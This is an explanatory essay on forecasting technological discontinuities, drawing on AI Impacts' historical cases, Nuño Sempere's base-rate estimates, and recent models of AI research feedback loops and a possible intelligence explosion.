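# Forecasting sudden leaps in technology and recognising them as they happen

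## What counts as a discontinuity in technology?

Most technology improves gradually, so extending the past trend usually gives a roughly correct forecast. A technological discontinuity is an advance far above that trend. The atomic bomb is the standard example. From gunpowder, around the year 800, to the strongest chemical explosive of 1942, explosives stayed within a few times the power of TNT, weight for weight. In August 1945 the United States dropped Fat Man on Nagasaki, a single bomb with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical cases of this kind to judge how AI might develop, estimates in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* that the bomb put explosives about seven thousand years ahead of their previous rate of progress. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) guesses that the jump occurred because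 matter holds roughly a hundred thousand times as much nuclear energy as chemical energy per unit of mass.

Few supposed leaps are as clear as this one. Growth can look explosive on a chart even when it is regular, and two people who accept the same figures may still disagree about whether there was a discontinuity. Much of the disagreement depends on which quantity they are tracking and how they think it was growing beforehand.

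### Trends and their shapes

A metric is a quantity whose progress someone follows, such as airspeed or explosive energy per kilogram, and a trend is the pattern in its past values. Growth is linear if the metric rises by the same amount every year and exponential if it rises by the same percentage. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a start-up that sells $1,000 worth of goods in its first year and doubles its sales every year, reaching about $2 million in the twelfth year. On an ordinary chart, its sales look almost flat for years and then shoot upward, as if the company had made a breakthrough, even though they grew by 100 percent every year.

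A logarithmic chart removes the illusion because its vertical axis gives equal distances to equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A company that doubles every year climbs the same distance each year, and its points fall on a straight line. If a quantity starts at a and grows by a factor r each year, then after t years it is x = a·rᵗ. Taking logarithms gives log x = log a + t·log r, which is a straight line whose slope depends only on r. MathBench's *Log transform straightens out exponential growth* makes the same point with bacteria. A gap or bend on the logarithmic chart is therefore evidence that exponential progress has left its trend, while steepness on the ordinary chart is not.

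A rarer pattern is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity rises. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains this pattern in discussing what might happen if AI speeds up AI research. A hyperbolic curve bends upward even on a logarithmic chart and reaches infinity at a definite date. No real quantity can become infinite, so every hyperbolic trend must fail before that date.

### Jumps, bends and acceleration

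Suppose that a metric has been rising by about two units a year. It might then outrun its past in any of these ways:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 40 | 42 | 44 |
| Slope change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 22 | 28 | 34 |
| Steady acceleration | 10 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 24 | 30 | 37 |

In a level jump, the metric jumps once and then keeps growing at its old rate of two units a year. In a slope change, the growth rate changes permanently, here from two units a year to six. Under steady acceleration, each year's gain is one unit larger than the last, so no single year stands out.

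Statisticians who study the effect of a new policy or treatment separate jumps from bends as a matter of routine. A *Systematic Review of Antimicrobial Drug Prescribing in Hospitals*, for instance, distinguishes an immediate change in the level of a trend line from a sustained change in its slope. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* gives the usual equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX + error

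T is time, counted from the event, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β₁ is then the old slope, β₂ the jump and β₃ the change of slope. In the table's level-jump series, the event is in year 5. The old trend would have given 18 that year and the actual value was 40, so β₂ is 22, and β₃ is zero. In the slope-change series, the event is in year 4, β₂ is zero and β₃ is 4. The method needs the date of the event and at least two measurements on each side of it, because one point doesn't determine a slope. In year 5, therefore, a single point far above the old line fits a one-off jump and the start of a faster trend equally well.

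Real cases often combine the two. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the group's main collection of cases, includes the flight of the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that took the airspeed record in 1956. The flight was 19 years ahead of the trend, and the record's average growth rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour each year. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries current without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and the rate increased to 5.7 kelvin a year around the discovery of a new ceramic in 1987. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. By contrast, the steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, but no faster trend followed, and a longer ship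 did not appear until 1899.

### Counting a leap in years

AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity in years of past progress, so that it can compare technologies as different as ships and superconductors. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Five years ago a metric stood at 600 units and had been growing by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the development came 95 years early and counts as a 95-year discontinuity. For a linear trend, the size is the total gain divided by the previous yearly gain, minus the years that actually passed.

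For an exponential trend, the same reasoning applies to factors instead of amounts. HMS *Warrior*, an iron-hulled warship of 1860, measured 6,039 tons, 43 percent more than the previous largest Royal Navy ship of the line, which measured 4,236. Since 1637 the record had grown by a little under half a percent a year. At that rate, a 43 percent rise takes about 77 years. The earlier record also dated from 1860, so there are no elapsed years to subtract.

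AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it represents ten to a hundred years of progress and large if it represents a hundred or more. A researcher also judges whether each one is "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-formed trend. A point above a line drawn through scattered or sparse data is not very surprising, even if it works out to many years of progress.

Some of the rules limit what the measure can detect. The calculation subtracts elapsed time, so a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress all at once scores zero, even though people at the time would have experienced a leap. When progress seems to have entered a faster phase, the researchers start a new trend at the third point, after which further fast progress counts as normal.

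The measure also detects sudden jumps much better than changes in growth rate. In the table above, the level jump scores 11 years, because 24 units at two a year is 12 years of progress, less the one year that passed. The slope change scores only two years in year 5, although the rate has tripled permanently and the series will overtake the level-jump series by year 10. The accelerating series never scores even one year. A count of discontinuities can therefore miss a large change in growth rate, as land speed records show. Shortly after the first jet-propelled car, growth in the record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it used a single linear trend for all the records. When the researchers split the same records into several linear trends, they found four discontinuities, the largest of 25 years.

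### The choice of metric and curve

So whether something counts as a discontinuity depends on both the metric and the assumed curve. In energy per kilogram, the atomic bomb was thousands of years ahead of any reasonable trend, and more than three thousand years ahead of a linear one. In energy per dollar, it may have been no improvement at all. AI Impacts puts the cost of TNT in 1920 at about $10,500 per ton, in 2014 money. Building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole wartime project is spread over the first nine bombs. The comparison is rough, since the TNT figure covers only the material and the bomb figure covers much more, but it gives no sign of a leap. An air force interested in what one aircraft can carry could therefore be right to call the bomb a discontinuity, while a treasury interested in the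 cost of destruction could be right to disagree.

Any invention can be measured in many ways. For the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, AI Impacts lists cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton and the number of injuries to workers, among others. Someone with enough freedom to choose the metric could find a discontinuity almost anywhere, so the group leaves out metrics that nobody cares about (its example is the number of live fish in Times Square).

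The choice of curve matters as much, as the Royal Navy's ships show. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) tracks the record tonnage of the navy's largest class of warship from 1637 to 1876. Measured against a trend that is linear up to 1804 and exponential afterwards, the series contains eleven discontinuities of more than ten years, the largest being *Warrior*. But a hyperbola also fits the same data. When 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage is plotted over time, the points fall roughly along a straight line heading down to zero, and no ship is as much as ten years ahead of that trend.

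The last ships in the series are not far ahead of the hyperbola, but this is weak evidence that the hyperbola is right and that no discontinuity occurred. The curve reaches infinite tonnage in about 1869, so a ship built in 1860 could be at most nine years ahead of it, whatever its size. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the navy's exponential trend but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola, the most the curve allowed in 1858.

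The case for a hyperbolic trend is stronger for the earlier ships. AI Impacts looked briefly for causes and found no dramatically new technology in three of the ships that count as discontinuities against the exponential trend, the *Ville de Paris*, the *Hibernia* and the *Queen*. This is what we would expect if growth was simply accelerating and the exponential was the wrong trend to compare it with. *Warrior*, by contrast, had an iron hull at a time when wooden ships were reaching the limits of their material. Growth probably accelerated over a long period, with one or two real jumps near the end, though the figures alone do not establish this. AI Impacts generally assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly have some other shape, and a reader who does not assume this will count fewer leaps.

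The forecaster Nuño Sempere had the same difficulty with the time it takes to travel round the world. In *Discontinuous Progress*, a linear extrapolation yields about four discontinuities, but Sempere thinks a curve is a more natural fit, and concludes that whether any point counts as a discontinuity depends on the model used to extrapolate. There is a similar dispute about AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) attributes recent gains to two successive technologies, each improving quickly at first and then flattening, while others see a single exponential.

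### Sudden capability, sudden effect, sudden knowledge

Everything so far concerns capability, meaning what the best existing device can do. Even when capability improves gradually, a technology's effects on society can change suddenly, and so can an observer's knowledge of it.

Steady growth in a technology's capability can have sudden effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the essayist Scott Alexander, imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, the only result is a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The growth would be a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but somewhere between 66 and 200 the AI overtakes the people whose work it can do. Alexander is explaining the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects abrupt change and thinks progress often looks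 gradual only afterwards, once somebody has worked out which metric to plot. A sudden jump in capability can also fail commercially. The *Great Eastern* was about four centuries ahead of the previous trend, but its first voyage to America took in $120,000 when its owners had expected $700,000, and it failed as a business.

With ChatGPT, the public's knowledge of language models changed suddenly. OpenAI released the chatbot at the end of November 2022, and by some estimates it had 100 million users two months later. Specialists had watched language models improve from one version to the next, but most of the public had seen none of those earlier versions. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) traces the chatbot back through decades of research.

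A commenter under one of Sempere's later posts used this gap to object to the whole enterprise. The commenter argued that with enough archives and hindsight, someone can always find a metric that rose smoothly, and that it helps nobody if a few specialists watched the metric rise without knowing what it would lead to. European shipbuilders had seen every intermediate size of ship, but the Aztecs had seen hardly any of the intermediate steps when they met the Spanish in 1519, and nor had Tokugawa Japan when it met American steam warships in 1853, after two centuries of near-isolation. On this argument, the useful question is whether a development was sudden for the people who had to decide what to do about it.

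The objection is correct that a development can surprise people even when it fits a smooth trend in records they never saw. Measuring discontinuities is still useful, because the same method works from any observer's position. A Japanese official who extrapolated from Japanese ships would have put the American squadron far ahead of the trend, while a naval architect in London with the European record would have found little out of line. The official would have been less surprised only with access to more information. No such information could have made the atomic bomb fit a trend, because nobody's records contained a bomb halfway between TNT and Fat Man.

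The distinction also applies to forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that AGI could arrive soon without arriving abruptly. It also describes a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research inside the laboratories before the economy shows any sign of it. Researchers there might see rapid but continuous progress, while people outside, who could extrapolate only from released models, would be in much the same position as the official in 1853.

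## How often has technology jumped?

AI Impacts tried to find out how often technology has jumped by collecting cases of abrupt progress. Between about 2015 and 2019, its researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden steps. They also offered a reward of $50 to $500 for a strong historical example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*.

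AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions. For each one the researchers took up, they looked for a metric that the change should have affected and enough old data to establish a trend. Often they found no usable data, and they left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

The completed cases cover 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years in these trends, 39 of which exceeded a century. Twenty of the 88 are robust, meaning they depart clearly from the trend, and 14 of those exceed a century. The 14 come from ten events, because a single event can produce discontinuities in several trends. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contain at least one large, robust discontinuity.

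The earliest of the ten events is the Pyramid of Djoser, from about 2650 BC. According to AI Impacts, the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen, and the pyramid stood 62.5 metres high. The next two, the *Great Eastern* and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, both date from 1858. The others are the second cable (1866), the German gun that shelled Paris from 75 miles away (1918), the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic (1919), New York's George Washington Bridge (1931), the atomic bomb (1945), the first intercontinental missile (1957) and the ceramic superconductor of 1987. The bridge is a clear case, because the longest suspension span had grown by an average of 3.8 metres a year for a century and the bridge then added more than 500 metres at once (Korzekwa, 2020, *Description vs simulated prediction*).

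The table sets three of these events beside three famous advances that were not discontinuities on the metrics studied:

| Advance | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
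| AlexNet, 2012 | Error rate in labelling images | under 10 |
| Penicillin, 1940s | US deaths from syphilis | under 10 |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | under 10 |

The failures are not all equally informative. The chess record is long and very smooth, so a single point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognising images helped start the current era of AI, had only two years of earlier competition results to compare with, which is hardly a trend. Deaths from syphilis were already falling when penicillin arrived, and they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used the drug widely. The previous treatment, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked nearly as well for patients who could tolerate it.

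The size of the telegraph's 2,085-year jump also depends on the length of the message. The first cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so it was a huge advance for very short messages but possibly no advance for long ones. A ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month.

### Why a third is too high

People suggested the cases because they looked like leaps, and the researchers then favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain one, so it doesn't follow that a third of all technological trends contain a leap like these.

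To see how much this could matter, suppose that 40 out of 1,000 trends contain a large jump. People remember and suggest 20 of those, along with 40 smooth trends that merely sound dramatic. A researcher who investigates all 60 suggestions will find a jump in one in three, although the true rate is one in 25. But if people were no better than chance at picking trends with jumps, their suggestions would be as good as a random sample and the rate would need no correction. The 32 percent is compatible with either situation, so AI Impacts offers it only as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

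The upper bound is not strict, because the group examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. The bound also leaves out the first appearance of something new. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number in the world went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by the group's measure. Counting such events would make discontinuities universal and uninteresting, but leaving them out also excludes some very important inventions.

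That page, written before the study was complete, calls the base rate "extremely low" and mentions around five verified examples. The group revised its view somewhat after finishing the study. Katja Grace, reporting the results in 2020, wrote that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. But the researchers later found many in places where they were not particularly looking, so she came to think their search methods had been poor.

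The jumps are also bunched together. Four of the ten large, clear events concern the speed of getting something across the Atlantic, so the ten are not fully independent pieces of evidence. Of the 88 discontinuities, 73 occur in 16 trends, all of which track a desirable feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, rather than how well the product does its job. Six trends come closer to measuring performance, and they contain two discontinuities, neither equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Three trends that approximate overall value, including the cost-effectiveness of explosives, contain none. Overall value is hard to measure, so jumps there could have escaped notice. Still, a forecaster who cares about cost or usefulness should probably expect fewer leaps than one who follows record sizes and speeds.

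Lasting changes in the rate of progress were about as common as large jumps. Grace found at least one fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a discontinuity. Only 20 trends had any discontinuity, so most of the trends that jumped also changed speed at one of their jumps. Grace describes the count as a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to take seriously the possibility that more fast progress will follow.

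### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, tried to avoid the selection problem by letting other people choose the technologies. He took 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, assuming its editors had not been thinking about discontinuities when they compiled it. For each one he read a little, usually the Wikipedia article, and judged whether there had been a leap. He thought 19 had plausibly had one, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not.

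The leaps in 12 of the 50 technologies (24 percent) seemed big to him: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA). He guessed that closer investigation would confirm about a third of these as large and clear in AI Impacts' sense. That would be four of the 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to about 10 percent.

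The list is a much better sample than AI Impacts', but the judgements are looser. The database counts aviation on the grounds that the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them", which is a view about two people and doesn't identify a metric. AI Impacts' series of airspeed records starts in 1903, the year of the Wrights' first powered flight, and its only discontinuity comes in 1956. The two studies don't really contradict each other here, because one is about whether flight itself arrived suddenly and the other is about whether aircraft suddenly got faster.

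Sempere's database lists the transistor leap only as a "maybe", and attributes it to the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible. MOSFETs were at first slower and less reliable than the transistors they later replaced. Computations per dollar, arguably what buyers cared about, kept improving at practically the same rate when the MOSFET appeared in 1959.

Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them, and suggested pooling many people's judgements. The 24 percent figure doesn't use pooled judgements, so it could easily be off by a large factor.

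Sempere also estimated how long technologies take to leap. Leaving out printing, he measured the time from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later, to its first big discontinuity. The eleven waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which suggests a chance of roughly 1 percent a year. But this average includes only technologies that did eventually leap, and it depends heavily on the starting date. When he counted from the first mention of each technology, including those with ancient origins, the average wait rose to 1,055 years and the yearly chance fell to about 0.1 percent.

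### Which figure is too low?

A researcher from AI Impacts replied that Sempere's 8 percent seemed reasonable but might be too high. People had suggested technologies to AI Impacts, and its researchers had quickly checked whether each one looked promising before gathering data and doing the calculation. The 32 percent describes only the trends that reached the calculation stage. Sempere's quick reading of Wikipedia was more like the preliminary check, so it made sense to multiply his 24 percent by the share of promising cases that survive a proper investigation.

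Eight technologies appeared in both projects, which allowed a rough test of that share. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found large, clear ones in three of those seven. That is about 43 percent, so a third might be too low. But many entries on the list were whole fields. Robotics, for example, includes many technologies, and the field counts as discontinuous if any one of them leaps. The researcher concluded that the rate for a single, narrower technology was probably well below the rate for a field.

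Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to be conclusive. If the true share were 32 percent, a sample of eight would contain three successes 27 percent of the time and two successes 28 percent of the time. He also divided his list into broad and narrow technologies and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of each. This is only weak evidence against the idea that broad fields leap more often, because the same person judged both the breadth of the technologies and the size of their leaps.

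Sempere himself thought that AI Impacts' figure left out real leaps, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press, because it required a clear trend and the records were too poor to show one. AI Impacts had found that the real price of books in England dropped sharply after the press, but that a similar drop had come not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. The second drop was therefore not unusual, and the data were too uncertain to support a confident conclusion. Sempere is right that missing records should not count as evidence of smooth progress if the aim is to count every leap in history. But AI Impacts' stricter test is more useful to a forecaster who already has a good trend and wants to know how often good trends fail.

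Hindsight may also hide leaps, as the commenter under Sempere's post objected. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, notes that telecommunications performance, measured as bandwidth times distance, doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. Yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity, and a single double-exponential curve, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, fits more than 150 years of data. Probably few forecasters would have drawn that curve before fibre optics arrived.

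But earlier progress can also be real and visible at the time. Korzekwa was often surprised to find that lesser-known advances had shrunk or eliminated a supposed leap. During the Second World War, for example, researchers developed the argon flash, an explosively driven light source far brighter than anything before it. A physicist who knew about argon flashes would have been less impressed by the brightness of the first laser, in 1960, than the public was.

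Sempere denied that he had treated sudden leaps as gradual progress. He counted radar as a big discontinuity, even though it went through several wartime versions that were each only a little better than the last, because progress was so fast and did so much damage to the German submarine campaign. He added that if he had missed some leaps by accepting gradual explanations too readily, 24 percent would be a lower bound.

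### A base rate to start from

Some people doubt that forecasts should rely much on such figures. In a 2021 discussion that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues published as a transcript, the AI researcher Rohin Shah started from a chance of about 5 percent that a new technology would have an immediate, outsized effect. He assumed this figure rather than counting cases. Rob Bensinger replied that the record of technology in general is of very little use once you know what kind of thing you are dealing with. Most shops don't sell books, but that gives a customer who has walked into a bookshop no reason to worry. He thought nobody in 1800 could have used the history of ships and buildings to predict how powerful a bomb based on unknown physics would be.

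Shah accepted that new physics would be a good reason to move away from 5 percent, but thought the historical record was still of some use, since technologies may share something that nobody has yet identified. A base rate is most useful before a forecaster knows the mechanism, and should count for less as the forecaster learns about it. The disagreement is then about how much anyone knows about the mechanism in a given case.

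According to *miri conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Shah also thought that Sempere's 24 percent was too high a starting point for AI, partly for a reason that applies to any technology. The 24 percent is the chance of a big leap at some point in a field's whole history, whereas a forecaster usually wants to know the chance of one in a particular period.

If nothing else is known about a broad technology, a defensible starting estimate is a roughly 10 percent chance that it will make a large, clear leap at some time in its history. An estimate of 5 percent, or perhaps 15, would also fit the evidence. Sempere estimates a 10 percent chance that a technology is the kind that leaps and, if it is, a 1 percent chance of a leap each year. Together these give about 0.1 percent a year, the same average that AI Impacts found for its trends. The match is partly luck, because AI Impacts'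 figure is too high for ordinary trends, which nobody selected for their jumps. It may also be too low for modern trends, because it includes long early periods with few records and little progress.

At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a large leap in any given decade is about 1 percent. Even that may be too high for a metric that is already improving quickly. To jump a century ahead, a quantity that grows by half a percent a year must suddenly rise by 65 percent, while one that doubles every two years must rise about a quadrillionfold. For fast-moving fields, it makes more sense to forecast a ten-year leap, which would take a 32-fold rise at the faster pace, but neither study gives a reliable base rate for leaps of that size.

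## What produces a sudden leap?

The size of a leap and its date often have different causes. Physics determined how much more powerful the atomic bomb would be than TNT, but the year it was built depended on World War II and on how much money the United States was willing to spend.

### New physics and new money

Atomic nuclei store far more energy than any chemical reaction could release. That explains why there was so much room for improvement, but not why the improvement came in one step. In principle, the first nuclear devices could have been weak and later ones a little stronger each year.

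AI Impacts points to several features of the bomb that may explain why this did not happen. A nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Physicists recognised the possibility late, when a huge programme was already worthwhile. The United States then spent about $23 billion, in 2018 money, on the Manhattan Project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Uranium and plutonium were also so scarce that the engineers had good reason to make the first device a usable weapon. The laser is a useful contrast. It also exploited a new principle, and in some respects its advantage over older lamps was as large as the bomb's over TNT. But lasers were cheap to build and improve, and the first one had little practical use. New physics makes much better performance possible, and a leap is likely when small steps towards it are impossible or pointless.

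Even then, the leap may come slightly after the discovery. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. The first ceramic superconductor, found in 1986, worked at roughly that temperature, only 26 years ahead of the trend. The following year, a related material raised the record above 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend.

A burst of spending can produce a leap without any new science. AI Impacts found no better explanation for the size of the *Great Eastern* than that its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship was a good idea. The German gun that shelled Paris in 1918 was inaccurate, fired a small shell and wore out its barrels quickly. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but nobody had wanted one until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians. Such leaps are likely to be level jumps, because a buyer who spends five times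 the usual sum once will probably not do so again the next year.

Money can also change when a leap happens without much changing its size. The first transatlantic telegraph cable would have been far faster than any ship whenever it started working. But the businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay one, repeatedly raising money and putting in much of his own. He may have brought the cable forward by years.

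### Capacity waiting for a missing part

An overhang is capacity that builds up unused until one missing piece lets people use it all at once. For early aircraft, the missing piece was range. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it had been able to cross the Atlantic. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required a range of some 1,600 miles. Aircraft became faster every year, but this didn't affect the transatlantic speed record while they couldn't fly that far. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, because aircraft speeds had been improving for 16 years.

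Missiles needed a leap in speed to cross an ocean at all, so they could not start with slow crossings and improve gradually. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is going when the engines stop. AI Impacts calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires a speed of about 7,000 knots, ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth. The fastest aircraft in its transatlantic series, from 1945, flew at 288 knots.

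Leaps are rare even though thresholds of usefulness are common. One explanation is that people pay to reach a valuable threshold early. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, manufacturers would, according to AI Impacts, be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would then jump without a jump in value for money. The atomic bomb fits this reasoning because it was a huge leap in energy per kilogram but not clearly an improvement in energy per dollar. The argument works only if people can foresee the threshold and buy their way to it. No one in 1910, for example, could have bought an aeroplane with the range to cross the Atlantic.

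### Old technology in a new use

Sometimes a leap comes from a new use for a technology that has hardly changed. Daniel Levinthal's *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998) compares this to the formation of a new species, when a population moves into a new habitat and then evolves quickly. His main example is radio. Heinrich Hertz built equipment to test a theory of electromagnetic waves, and others adapted much the same equipment to send telegraph signals without wires. Ships needed to communicate at sea, and their owners would pay for range, which had mattered little in Hertz's laboratory. New customers with new requirements then drove rapid development, first towards voice transmission and later towards broadcasting.

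Two of the leaps across the Atlantic also depended on equipment built for other purposes. Alcock and Brown flew a modified First World War bomber, and the *Great Eastern*, built to carry passengers to the Far East, laid the second telegraph cable in 1866. A forecaster who tracked only ocean liners, or only telegraph companies, would have missed part of what made these leaps possible.

### Feedback

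The causes described so far all involve a particular event, such as a discovery or a large order. Feedback does not need one. Suppose that A measures how good a technology is, and that a better version helps people to improve it further. A simple model is:

dA/dt = k·A^p

The left side is the rate of progress, k is a constant and p is the strength of the feedback. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, k·A^(p−1). If p is below 1, percentage growth slows as the technology improves. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, so percentage growth keeps rising and A reaches infinity after a time of A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1)), where A₀ is its starting value.

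Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. When p is above 1, the doublings therefore shorten by a constant factor, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite period.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply this model to a future in which AI does all AI research. A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. They estimate that p would be 1.39 and that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, as it does now. The table compares this with two weaker feedback loops that start at the same speed:

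| Strength of feedback (p) | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 13.3 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 1.39 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 14.1 |

If p is 1.39, the software doubles nine times in about 17 months. It is then 512 times as good as at the start and improving more than ten times as fast, so a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Under the model, infinitely many more doublings would follow within the next two months. That is impossible, so the model must fail by then, but it could be roughly right for the first year, and the change would still be enormous.

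### What diminishing returns do to p

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) splits the figure of 1.39 into two effects that add together. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which usually slows progress because the easy ideas are found first. The second is a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If algorithms that are 1 percent better make AI 0.5 percent more capable, and AI that is 1 percent more capable speeds up discovery by 1.6 percent, the loop adds 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 to p.

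Chan and colleagues estimate the direct effect at −0.01 and the effect of the loop through AI researchers at 1.40. Without the loop, p would be almost zero, and a fixed number of human researchers would improve the software by about the same amount each month. All the acceleration comes from the assumption that software twice as good does the work of twice as many researchers.

The 1.40 is suspiciously high because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Economists usually assume output less than doubles, because people duplicate each other's work. If this figure were only 1 and nothing else changed, p would be 0.99 and progress would slowly fade. But something else probably would change, since the historical data mainly determine the ratio between the returns to research and the rate at which ideas become harder to find. Keeping that ratio fixed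 gives a p of about 1.28. The ratio is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues take it from three areas of AI research, and in two of them the 90 percent range includes values too low for any acceleration. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. However, most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would raise p.

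### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

The strength of feedback can also change as a technology improves. Suppose training an AI model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a hundred times as efficient, training as a whole becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which p starts above 1 and falls below it as the unimproved process becomes the bottleneck. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

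*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Robots that can reach only the low branches make rapid progress at first and then contribute little, however many there are.

Experiments may be a more serious bottleneck, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and nobody outside the laboratories has the data to settle that. If they do have to grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion, but it could if small experiments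 are informative enough.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the loop is today. They measure AI capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over the same period, so productivity rose by about 9 percent per point.

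The comparison suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is uncertain. The staff probably overestimated their gains, so the true average may be below 9 percent. But the figure for the latest of the 16 points could be much higher than the average. The threshold also assumes that a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms 1 percent better. If the gain were 1.4 percent, the threshold would fall to about 11 percent. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a note published by METR (2026), they conclude that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out, and they do not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming.

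### How fast can the loop run?

The equation treats progress as continuous, but each cycle of a real feedback loop takes time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers running on computers whose speed they could double in two years. On the faster computers, they would need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. If building new chips always takes at least three months, however, the doublings eventually stop getting shorter, and speed grows exponentially, 16-fold a year, without ever reaching infinity.

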